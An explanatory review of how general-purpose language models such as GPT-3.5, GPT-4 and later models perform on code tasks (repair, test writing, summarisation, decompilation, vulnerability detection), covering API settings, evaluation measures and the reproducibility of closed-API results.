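# General-purpose language models on code tasks: what they can do, how they are compared, and whether closed-API results can be reproduced

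## Closed models, API requests and code tasks

A large language model is a program that continues text, including code. It computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, picks one, and repeats. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are offered for any text task, including software tasks. Both are closed models, which means OpenAI has not published their weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine the output. Customers could use them only online, and researchers mostly did so through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

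Software engineering researchers took up such models quickly. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, counted 78 papers with language-model experiments among roughly 425 at the field's main conference in 2024, and more than 70% of the papers they examined used OpenAI's models. Many such studies ask a general model to repair, test or check code and compare its score with that of a specialised model, one trained for code or for a single code task. Whether that comparison is fair, and whether anyone could get the same score a year later, depends on how companies train these models and how researchers call them.

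### Training and prompting

Pre-training gives a model its broad abilities. The developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early programming model made by fine-tuning GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on 159 GB of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers also fine-tune models on human judgements, rewarding answers that people prefer, which trains the models to follow instructions.

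In prompting, the user describes the task in the request and the model continues the text; its weights do not change. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the material to work on. A few-shot prompt also includes worked examples, such as three faulty functions with their corrections, before a fourth function for the model to correct.

### One request, field by field

To have an OpenAI model fix a faulty Python function, for example, a researcher's program sends a short structured message to OpenAI's servers, which return a reply in a similar form. OpenAI's reference page for this type of request, *Create chat completion*, lists about three dozen fields, but most experiments need only a few.

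The `model` field can hold a snapshot name or an alias. A snapshot is a dated version, such as gpt-4-0613, which OpenAI says it will not change. An alias is an undated name, such as gpt-4, which OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-4* shows the alias gpt-4 pointing to gpt-4-0613. In an older forum thread, *I got the GPT-4 API*, developers who had requested gpt-4 found gpt-4-0314 named in the reply. The same request therefore reached different models at different times, and only someone who had kept the replies could tell. Newer names can lack a date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for a flagship model of late 2026, lists only gpt-6-astra under "Snapshots".

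The `messages` field contains the text. A system message gives standing instructions ("You repair Python functions. Return only code."), and a user message contains the task, in this case the faulty function and perhaps the error it produced. The service joins them into one sequence of tokens for the model to continue, so changing the wording of either message changes the experiment.

Temperature, a number from 0 to 2, controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every candidate token a score, and the service divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has an over 99% chance at temperature 0.2, 73% at 1, and 62% at 2. At 0 the service should always take the top candidate, but identical requests can still produce different answers. The `seed` field fixes the starting point of the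 random draws, but OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at repeatable output and now marks the field as deprecated.

`max_completion_tokens` caps the length of the output. For models that reason before they answer, the cap includes the hidden reasoning, so a low cap can cut off a correct function partway and make it fail its tests. These models also accept a reasoning-effort setting, from "none" to "max", and a paper that doesn't report it describes its method incompletely. The `n` field let users request several answers at once, but newer models reject it, even when it is set to 1, so ten samples now take ten requests.

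Customers of a closed API cannot see the model's weights, its training data, the software and hardware that run it, or any instructions that the provider adds to their own. OpenAI has also deprecated `system_fingerprint`, the field of the reply that identified the configuration of its servers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that routing between models, access to tools and safety tuning have become part of what a user calls, while OpenAI discloses less about each generation. A score obtained through the API therefore measures the whole service, of which the model is one part, on the date of the test.

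### The tasks

Studies of language models on code mostly concern seven jobs:

- Generation: write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list.
- Repair: correct a loop that stops one item too early.
- Test writing: produce checks for a date parser, including one for 29 February.
- Translation: turn a Java class into Python that behaves the same way.
- Summarisation: describe a 40-line function in one sentence.
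- Vulnerability detection: decide whether a C function can write past the end of a buffer.
- Review: comment on a proposed change before a colleague merges it.

### Measures

For generation, repair and translation, the usual measure is whether the output passes unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. How much a pass means depends on how thorough the tests are, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes for every measure based on running code.

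Text-overlap scores such as BLEU count the short runs of words that an output shares with a reference answer. They suit summaries better than programs, because programs that do the same thing can share almost no text, and changing one character can make a program do the opposite. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex solutions overlapped considerably, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more working code.

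Vulnerability detection needs other measures. Suppose 10 of 100 functions are vulnerable, and a model flags 20 functions, 8 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, 8/20 or 0.40. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged, 8/10 or 0.80. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.53. Accuracy is misleading here because a model that flags nothing is right about 90 of the 100 functions but has a recall of zero.

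A model that samples its answers may fail a problem once and solve it on the next attempt. For this reason researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the c that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain only failures. With n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Averaging over all problems gives the published figure. It is tempting to take the measured rate of 0.30 and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, but that shortcut is biased and on average comes out too low.

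The result depends heavily on k, the number of answers generated per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, but the higher score assumes that someone has the tests and can pick out an answer that passes. Codex-S, another version of the model, solved 77.5% on that basis. It solved 44.5% when Chen and colleagues instead kept the answer, out of a hundred, to which the model had given the highest average probability.

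### "Not specifically trained for"

Comparisons of general and specialised models often assume that the general model was "not specifically trained for" code. This premise goes back to Chen and colleagues, who wrote that GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-3.5, "was not explicitly trained for code generation". On HumanEval, the GPT models without further code training scored close to zero. But general models already differed in how much code they were trained on. GPT-J, a general model from outside OpenAI whose training text was 8% GitHub code, solved about 11% of the problems. The models differed in other ways too, but even this modest share of code seems to have helped considerably.

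OpenAI's own account contradicts the premise for GPT-3.5. An OpenAI index of its models, since taken down but copied on the bookmarking site scuttle.klotz.me, described the GPT-3.5 series as trained on "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021". It listed code-davinci-002, a code-completion model, as the base of text-davinci-002, which led to text-davinci-003 and then to the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes code-davinci-002 as a Codex model whose training data included billions of lines of public source code. Other papers repeat this lineage, but this is weak confirmation because at least one of them, *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), cites OpenAI's index for it.

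Less is publicly known about how GPT-4 was trained. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the training data came from public and licensed sources, but it omits how the company assembled the dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety. The report does say that OpenAI included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pre-training. A general-purpose model can therefore have been trained on data from a particular benchmark, and readers learn of this only if the developer discloses it. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, but no public information shows how much of that gain came from more training code, better training code or a more capable model overall.

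A description of a research model's training data does not establish what the product was trained on either. Chen and colleagues described Codex's training files in detail but noted that GitHub's coding assistant used a different, production version. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), a study by outside researchers, tested the Codex model that OpenAI offered through its API. It lists the model's training data as unknown and acknowledges that the researchers could not rule out overlap with their test set.

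By late 2026 the premise hardly applies. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) describes the company's foundational reasoning model, the general model on which the coding product is built, as "trained on agentic tasks across software engineering, math, research, and more" (in agentic tasks, the model acts over many steps, using tools). *Models*, OpenAI's guide to its current range, recommends the general GPT-6 Astra for "complex reasoning and coding" and lists no separate coding model among the flagships.

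OpenAI again offered separate coding models in 2025 and 2026, under the revived Codex name, but appears to have folded them into its general line. *Deprecation notice*, a forum copy of an email to developers, gives 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for five of them, from gpt-5-codex to gpt-5.2-codex. *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) lists only general models as replacements, with gpt-5.5 replacing four of the five and gpt-5.4-mini replacing the smallest. The next in the series, gpt-5.3-codex, shuts down in April 2027, and OpenAI names the general model gpt-6-sol as its successor. In March 2023, OpenAI had likewise withdrawn the original Codex and sent its users to GPT-3.5 Turbo, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023).

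A recommended replacement does not necessarily inherit the older model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* does claim this for coding, calling GPT-5.4 the company's first mainline reasoning model to incorporate the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. The scores are consistent with the claim. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from software engineering tasks (57.7% to 56.8%), and slightly lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line (75.1% to 77.3%). OpenAI has not explained whether it carried the capabilities over by reusing training data or in some other way.

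A model can have read billions of lines of code without ever training on functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". Even when a model was built for code, it is often still true that it was not built for a particular code task. The effect of task-specific training can be measured. Codex was already a code model when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct, self-contained functions like those HumanEval asks for, and its single-answer score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. Researchers who prompt a closed model can truthfully report that they did no such training themselves, but they usually cannot know whether the provider did.

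### Reproducibility and replicability

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup, which for computational work means the original authors' artefacts (their code, data and instructions). A result is replicated when a different team obtains it with artefacts they developed completely independently. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, so older papers and badges may use them in the opposite sense.

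Rerunning a study of a closed model doesn't fit the ACM definition of replication or reproduction well. It is not a replication because the second team uses the first team's artefacts, but reproduction requires "the same measuring system", and the model behind the API may have changed since the first study. Angermeir and colleagues faced this problem and decided to use the two words interchangeably for repeating a study and analysing the results. Both definitions also require agreement "with stated precision". A paper that reports one percentage from one run states no precision, so a second team that gets a figure three points lower cannot tell whether the result held.

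## Writing, repairing and explaining code by prompting alone

To adapt a closed model to a code task, users can change only what they send and what their own program does with the reply. Most systems built this way repeatedly write a prompt, collect one or more answers, extract and run the code, and send back any error with a request to try again.

### The prompt, run and retry loop

QuixBugs is a set of 40 short, classic programs in Python and Java, each with a bug. One of them should compute the greatest common divisor of two integers:

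```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The last line should be `return gcd(b, a % b)`, where `a % b` is the remainder after dividing a by b. In the faulty version, the second number never changes, so unless it starts at zero, the function calls itself until Python stops it with an error.

Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, sent ChatGPT this function and asked, "Does this program have a bug? How to fix it?" ChatGPT recognised the Euclidean algorithm and replied that the code appeared to be correct. The researchers then sent an input that fails, 4 and 5, along with Python's error message about recursion depth. ChatGPT explained the endless loop and returned a version that stops when `a` is zero and otherwise calls `gcd(b % a, a)`. Given 4 and 5, the new function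 calls itself with 1 and 4, then with 0 and 1, and correctly returns 1.

A person ran that exchange by hand, but Xia and Zhang (2023), in *Keep the Conversation Going*, automated it with a tool called ChatRepair, which used the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. ChatRepair's prompt starts with an earlier bug fix from the same project as an example. It then gives the faulty function with a marker in place of the faulty line, followed by the original line and the name, failing line and error message of one failing test. The prompt ends by asking for the line that belongs at the marker, which makes the code easy to extract. When a model returns a whole function surrounded by explanation, the program has to find where the code begins and ends, and a mistake there can make a correct answer fail.

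ChatRepair samples at temperature 1 to get varied answers. The tool inserts each answer into the project, compiles it and runs the tests. If the original test still fails in the same way, the next message reports only that. If something new goes wrong, the message gives the name of the newly failing test, the failing line and the error. Every request also repeats the initial prompt and the earlier attempts, so each request becomes more expensive as the conversation grows. After three attempts, ChatRepair discards the history and starts again.

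Xia and Zhang measured the effect of several of these choices on 80 one-line bugs, counting a bug as patched if the tool found a patch that passed all the tests. The tool patched 55 bugs when the first prompt had no information about the failure. Adding the test's name and error message raised this to 59, and adding the failing line raised it to 64. Including the whole test function gave 61 and cost about a third more per bug. Including one example fix gave 65 instead of 64, but cut the average number of attempts from 22 to 10. Because the answers are random samples, differences of two or three bugs could be chance. The rise from 55 to 64 is better evidence that a model repairs code more often when it receives details of the failure.

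### Repair

In their main experiment, Sobania and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fix each of the 40 Python programs in four independent requests, made in December 2022 and January 2023. They first removed the comments, because some contained the solution. ChatGPT fixed 19 programs at least once, but only two in all four attempts. Their results table shows 32 correct answers out of 160, an average success rate of 20% per request.

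Earlier studies had reported 21 fixes for Codex, 19 for CoCoNut (a model trained on past bug fixes) and 7 for ten older repair tools combined. Sobania and colleagues counted a working rewrite of a function as a fix only if ChatGPT had dealt with the original bug.

They then returned to the 21 unsolved programs and, when the first reply was wrong, gave ChatGPT one hint, usually a failing input with the expected output or the error message. This brought the total solved to 31. ChatGPT solved three of the 12 additional programs on the new attempt before receiving any hint, so the hints can account for at most nine.

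When Xia and Zhang ran ChatGPT on the same 40 programs, it fixed all of them even without feedback. They told it where each bug was and sampled many more answers, which probably explains most of the gap between 19 and 40 programs fixed.

Their harder test used Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects. ChatRepair correctly fixed 114 of 255 bugs in version 1.2 and 48 of 82 in version 2.0, or 162 of 337 in total. The 337 were among the more tractable of the collection's 829 bugs. The 255 needed changes within a single function, and the 82 needed a change to a single line. ChatRepair could make up to 200 attempts at a one-line or one-block repair and up to 100 at a whole function.

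Xia and Zhang put the cost at $0.42 per bug, or about 210,000 tokens at the $0.002 per 1,000 tokens they paid. This excludes the work of locating the bug, which they assumed was already done, and of deciding which patches were correct, which they did by hand.

The feedback loop raised the number of bugs ChatGPT fixed from 80 to 114 on Defects4J 1.2 and from 25 to 48 on version 2.0. Without test information or conversation, its 80 fixes on version 1.2 were fewer than the 99 that an earlier study had reported for Codex. A failing test can supply information that the code lacks. One fix required the condition `!isLenient()`, which appeared nowhere in the faulty function, but the failing test was named `testNonFiniteDoublesWhenLenient`.

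A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (Ye, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) examined 64 test-passing patches from repair tools that predate large language models, and rejected 33 as overfitted, meaning that they satisfied the tests without repairing the program properly. ChatRepair reduces this risk by asking for alternatives once it has a passing patch. For one bug, the first passing patch checked only whether a type was a constructor, and a later one added the missing check for an interface. A developer still has to choose among the candidates. Some of ChatRepair's correct patches may also have been memorized, since 77 of the 212 were identical to the developers' published fixes.

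By 2026, developers no longer needed to build this loop themselves, because coding agents could search a project for the relevant code, edit it and run the tests without anyone marking the faulty line. SWE-Bench Pro tests this harder kind of work, so its scores cannot be compared with ChatRepair's 48% on selected bugs.

### Writing tests

A unit test sets up a situation, then uses an assertion to state the result the program should produce. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No More Manual Tests?*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo to write one test for each of 1,000 Java methods from 185 open-source projects. The prompt contained the method, the name and fields of its class, and the signatures of the class's other methods. Of these tests, 42.1% compiled and 24.8% passed. The researchers inspected the failures and found that every one came from a mistake in the test rather than a bug in the program.

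AthenaTest, a model fine-tuned to write tests, did worse, with 18.8% of its tests compiling and 14.4% passing. Its developers had not released it, so Yuan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. The original might have scored differently. EvoSuite, an older search-based tool, reached 91.4%. It discards invalid tests as it works and fills in the expected results by running the existing program, so its tests should nearly always pass.

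ChatGPT's 248 passing tests covered about as much of the code as the projects' own tests. Five experienced Java developers, who did not know which tests were ChatGPT's, found the two sets about equally readable and usable.

To raise the number of usable tests, Yuan and colleagues built ChatTester, which asks ChatGPT to describe what the method should do, then asks for the test, and then sends back any compiler errors. Without the description, ChatGPT wrote one test that replaced the seventh character of "Hello World" with a hyphen and expected "Hello-World". The seventh character is the W, so the correct result is "Hello -orld". With the description, ChatGPT wrote a correct assertion for the same method. On 100 further methods, ChatTester produced 34.3% more tests that compiled and 18.7% more that passed.

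Compiling a test can show that it is broken, but a test that compiles and passes may still be too weak to catch a bug. Mutation testing measures how well tests catch bugs by running them on mutants, which are copies of the program with a deliberate fault added. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used mutation scores to assess coding agents on 165 open-source applications. The agents had to write a complete test suite for each application from a detailed specification, without the code. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the mutants at an average cost of $10.56 per application, and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1% at $2.18. The other four models scored below 40%.

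Broken tests, the main problem in 2023, had become much rarer. On the original applications, 96.1% of Claude Opus 5's tests passed, as did 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's. The suites missed faults because they left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files, and a mutant ignored all files but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tested it with two and caught it. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites were also about a fifth the size of the reference suites.

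The same agents were much better at writing programs than at testing them. GPT-6 Astra's implementations, written from the same specifications, passed 92.7% of the reference tests, so unclear specifications do not explain the weak test suites. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of each application to experiment with raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Someone who lets an agent write both a program and its tests can therefore get a mostly correct program with tests that would miss many of its remaining faults.

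### Summaries and explanations

Early studies judged generated code summaries by comparing them with comments that developers had written, because running a program cannot show whether a description of it is good. *Automatic Code Summarization via ChatGPT* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with three specialised models in this way on 14,918 Python functions. The best of the three, CodeT5, was a code model fine-tuned for summarisation.

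Prompt wording had a large effect. In a trial on 50 functions, asking ChatGPT for a "short" comment gave a BLEU score of 4.85. Asking for a short comment "in one sentence" raised the score to 10.66, because about 90% of the developers' comments were one sentence long. A limit of 40 words did not help, and in one example ChatGPT exceeded it by writing 50 words.

On the full test set, ChatGPT with the one-sentence prompt scored 10.28 on BLEU, and CodeT5 scored 20.0. On METEOR, another overlap measure, they were nearly level at 14.40 and 14.7. ChatGPT tended to cover the content and then add detail, and the formulas suggest that this lowered its BLEU score more than its METEOR score. BLEU penalises words that are not in the reference, whereas METEOR, as Sun and colleagues used it, mostly rewards covering the words that are in it.

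For a function that its developer had commented "Establish a connection to druid broker", CodeT5 generated "Get the connection to druid broker". ChatGPT's comment used the right verb, "establish", and added that the function returns the connection. A developer might well prefer ChatGPT's comment, but the fine-tuned models had an advantage in overlap scores because they had learned the length and style of this dataset's comments from training examples.

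*Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) supports this reading. It found that most automatic measures correlated weakly or negatively with human ratings. GPT-4's scores correlated more strongly, at 0.28 to 0.65 for most of the models whose summaries it rated. The study also found that GPT-4 did not rate summaries higher when the prompt included examples, and that elaborate prompts did not reliably beat a plain instruction.

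Not every model can act as a judge. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measured how well models' judgments agreed with people's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python when judging whether a summary contained the right information, while GPT-3.5 stayed below 0.2.

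The specialised models' lead in summarisation looks doubtful when better measures are used. The review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) includes a study in which GPT-4, given prompts written for the task, outperformed fine-tuned models. Overlap scores are also a poor guide to the quality of newer general models' summaries. In one comparison in *Agent4cs* (2026), GPT-5's summaries overlapped slightly less with the reference text than GPT-4o's did (0.154 against 0.161 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences), yet the language models acting as judges rated GPT-5's higher.

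Explaining what is wrong with a program is harder than describing a working one. Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, took 150 requests for help from a Finnish online course in the programming language Dart. They sent Codex (code-davinci-002) and gpt-3.5-turbo the exercise and the student's code, and asked for suggestions without a solution. The researchers compared the two models on 30 of the requests, with prompts in English and in Finnish:

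| Share of replies that mentioned | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, Finnish | Codex, English | Codex, Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one real problem | 90% | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| every real problem | 57% | 53% | 13% | 17% |
| a problem that did not exist | 40% | 23% | 40% | 43% |

GPT-3.5, the general model, did better than Codex, the code model, but GPT-3.5 was descended from a Codex model, code-davinci-002. It had probably kept much of Codex's knowledge of code and gained from later training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Codex's replies also often contained repeated or irrelevant text, as 60% of its English replies did, while GPT-3.5's never did.

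GPT-3.5 was still an unreliable tutor. It found every problem in 55% of the 150 requests and reported a nonexistent one in 48%. It told one student to delete an extra closing brace that was not there, a mistake that compiling the code would have exposed. Hellas and colleagues also found that 65% of the replies effectively contained a full solution, despite the instruction to leave it out.

### Decompilation

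Software companies usually distribute programs as machine code and keep the source code private. Decompilation reconstructs source code from the machine code. The strictest form, matching decompilation, requires the new source to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original program.

Volunteers have long reverse-engineered old video games to run them on new machines, modify them or preserve them. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported in October 2026 that decomp.dev, a site where they shared tools and tracked their progress, was closing. Its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, but that general models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work far quicker, given "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". Encounter said this had broken the community, partly because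 newcomers used AI to finish other people's projects without contributing to them.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026), a developer's account of one of the larger projects, describes three months of using AI agents to rebuild a popular first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009) and reports that 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte. The project used more than two million times as many tokens as ChatRepair's $0.42 bought in 2023.

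TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the sudden progress in decompilation partly to having an answer to check against. An agent can write a function, compile it, compare the bytes with the original and revise the function until they match. This check is much stronger than a test suite, which tries only some inputs. Half of the patches that Ye and colleagues examined passed every test and were still wrong, whereas a function that compiles to the same bytes does the same thing as the original. A match doesn't show that the code is readable, because variable names and comments normally leave no trace in the compiled instructions. The check also protects only projects that require a match. Koebler quotes Encounter's complaint that others had rushed out "barely-functional" versions of games while volunteers were still decompiling them.

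Measurements on new programs show how fast this ability improved. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering challenges built from private programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

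### Rare languages, private libraries and long contexts

Prompting seems to work best when the answer can be checked by running the code and when the task resembles public code and text, which would explain most of these results. Feedback from tests helped ChatGPT repair programs, and exact matching made decompilation much easier. GPT-3.5 often reported nonexistent problems in students' code when nobody ran it. The QuixBugs programs, all of which ChatGPT eventually fixed, are textbook algorithms that are common on the web.

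The programs that agents wrote for TestSuiteBench fit this explanation less well. The agents could run their own code but had no reference tests, and their programs still passed up to 92.7% of those tests. They did have a specification, typically more than 5,000 words long, that covered every behaviour the reference tests checked. Such a detailed specification seems to partly make up for not having tests to run. For 30 applications, Egashira and colleagues replaced their specification with the developers' own documentation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. A better explanation may be that prompting works when the model can find out what correct behaviour is from a test, an error message, the original program or a thorough description.

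Evidence on less common programming languages is mixed. Dart is much less widely used than Python, yet GPT-3.5 found at least one real problem in most of the Dart programs. But beginners' exercises are similar in every language, so the model could rely on what it had learned from other languages. *XREPOTEST* (2026) tested models on writing unit tests for whole projects in several languages. GPT-5.2 had the highest mutation scores, but only 19.6% for Go, 6.3% for Ruby and 4.1% for Rust. None of these languages is obscure, and the tools for creating mutants differ between them, so the results do not show that unfamiliarity caused the low scores.

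Private libraries seem to be a weakness, since a model cannot have learned functions that nobody published. ChatGPT's unit tests show the kind of error that tends to result. About nine in ten of the common compiler errors that Yuan and colleagues counted in these tests came from names the compiler could not find, most often class names. The tests were for public projects, so publication alone does not prevent such errors, and the model also needs the relevant definitions in its prompt.

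More recent models handle unfamiliar code better. Afridi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4.1 wrote Python well with libraries that were probably unfamiliar to it, although users still had to write prompts carefully and check the results. GPT-6 Astra's success on the private programs in SRE-Bench is stronger evidence that a model can work on code it has never seen, at least when it can inspect the program.

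Supplying those definitions used to be difficult because prompts had to be short. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at once, whereas GPT-4.1 can handle about a million, enough for many complete projects. More context sometimes helps. *Commenting Higher-level Code Unit* (2025) found that models summarised whole files better from the full code than from a shortened version or summaries of its parts.

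A model that can accept a long document may still miss parts of it. In TestSuiteBench, mutation scores tended to be lower for specifications with more sections. This tendency was slight for Claude Opus 5 (a correlation of −0.16) and clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol (−0.42).

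## Judging code: vulnerability detection and review

When a model writes or repairs a function, researchers can usually test it by running it. A verdict that a function is safe is harder to check, because a function can pass every test and still have a flaw. Researchers therefore usually score vulnerability detectors by comparing each verdict with a label, "vulnerable" or "safe", but these labels are often wrong.

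Most labels in vulnerability datasets come from the history of open-source projects. If developers changed a function while fixing a security flaw, dataset builders usually label its old version as vulnerable. But a fix often also changes harmless code. For instance, to stop a function from writing too much data, developers may give it an extra argument and then have to edit every function that calls it. This rule labels all those callers as vulnerable too.

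The evidence may also lie outside the function. A function that divides a total by a number from its caller will crash if the number is zero, but whether that can happen depends on the callers, which are not included in the model's input. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 300 functions labelled as vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Only 151 were vulnerable, and recognising each of them required information from outside the function. Yet 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed had defined the task as judging single functions.

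### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against CodeBERT

In *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection*, Zhou, Zhang and Lo (2024) compared prompted general models with a specialised one. They took security fixes from 20 open-source C and C++ projects and labelled every function that a fix had changed as vulnerable. For each of these, they added a randomly chosen unchanged function from the same file, labelled as safe, which gave a balanced test set of 368 functions. The specialised model was CodeBERT, a code model with about 125 million weights, which they fine-tuned on functions labelled in the same way. Other researchers have since tried to rerun the study.

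With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 had to answer whether a function contained a vulnerability, using one of two set sentences. It labeled every function safe, so on the balanced test set its accuracy was 50%, its recall was 0%, and its precision was undefined. Telling the model that it was an experienced developer who knew security well made no difference, nor did adding the project and file names.

Worked examples did help. Zhou and colleagues tried three kinds: vulnerable code illustrating the 25 most dangerous weaknesses in a public catalogue, random functions from the training set, and the training functions most similar to the one being tested. The table shows selected results, including those for GPT-4, which they ran on only the first half of the test set because of its cost.

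| Model and prompt | Functions tested | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 368 | 50.0% | undefined | 0% | undefined |
| GPT-3.5, five similar examples | 368 | 59.8% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-3.5, three random and three similar examples | 368 | 62.7% | 76.3% | 36.8% | 49.7% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 368 | 60.3% | 62.3% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 184 | 60.3% | 67.3% | 40.2% | 50.3% |
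| GPT-4, catalogue examples | 184 | 75.5% | 73.7% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 184 | 56.0% | 57.3% | 46.7% | 51.5% |

Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, with its most accurate prompt, outperformed CodeBERT by 4.0% in accuracy and 22.5% in precision but underperformed it by 44.8% in recall. These are relative differences; in percentage points, GPT-3.5 was 2.4 higher in accuracy, 14.0 higher in precision, and 16.5 lower in recall. Zhou and colleagues divided the accuracy and precision differences by CodeBERT's scores, but divided the recall difference by GPT-3.5's score of 36.8%. Dividing it by CodeBERT's 53.3% gives a recall deficit of 31%.

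The percentages mean that GPT-3.5 found roughly 68 of the 184 vulnerable functions and CodeBERT roughly 98. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 21 of the 184 safe functions and CodeBERT about 60. GPT-3.5 was thus the more cautious detector, but it's hard to call it the better one. Its lead in accuracy is about nine functions, and its result was the best from 11 prompt settings that Zhou and colleagues tried on the same test set.

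GPT-4's lead was much larger. With the catalogue examples, it found 73 of 92 vulnerable functions and raised 26 false alarms, while CodeBERT found 43 and raised 32. The reported 34.8% gain in accuracy is again relative and equals 19.5 percentage points. Only this prompt produced such a gain; with the other three, GPT-4's accuracy was between 59.2% and 61.4%. The lowest figure came from combining random and similar examples, which had worked best for GPT-3.5, so a prompt chosen for one model may work poorly for another.

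### How rare vulnerabilities change precision

Zhou and colleagues used a balanced test set to save money, and they acknowledge that it inflates their results. Vulnerable functions are rare in real software, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than real finds. If p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, r is recall, and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of safe functions that the detector flags), then

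precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Among 1,000 functions of which half are vulnerable, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 100, so its precision is 80%. If only 2% are vulnerable, the same detector correctly flags 16 of 20 and wrongly flags 196 of 980, so its precision falls to 16/212, or about 7.5%. A developer would have to check about 13 flagged functions to find one real flaw. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

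The same formula gives a rough estimate of how precise the detectors in Zhou and colleagues' study would be on such code. GPT-4's best precision would fall from 73.7% to about 5%, GPT-3.5's from 76.3% to about 6%, and CodeBERT's from 62.3% to about 3%. This assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same outside the test set, which they may not.

### A 94% score and the labels behind it

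A few months before Zhou and colleagues' study, *ChatGPT for Vulnerability Detection, Classification, and Repair* (Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2023) reported a wide advantage for specialised models. The comparison used BigVul, a dataset of about 188,000 C and C++ functions with roughly 20 safe functions for each vulnerable one. GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 10% and GPT-4 had 29%, while AIBugHunter, a tool that uses fine-tuned models, reached 94% with only 120 million weights.

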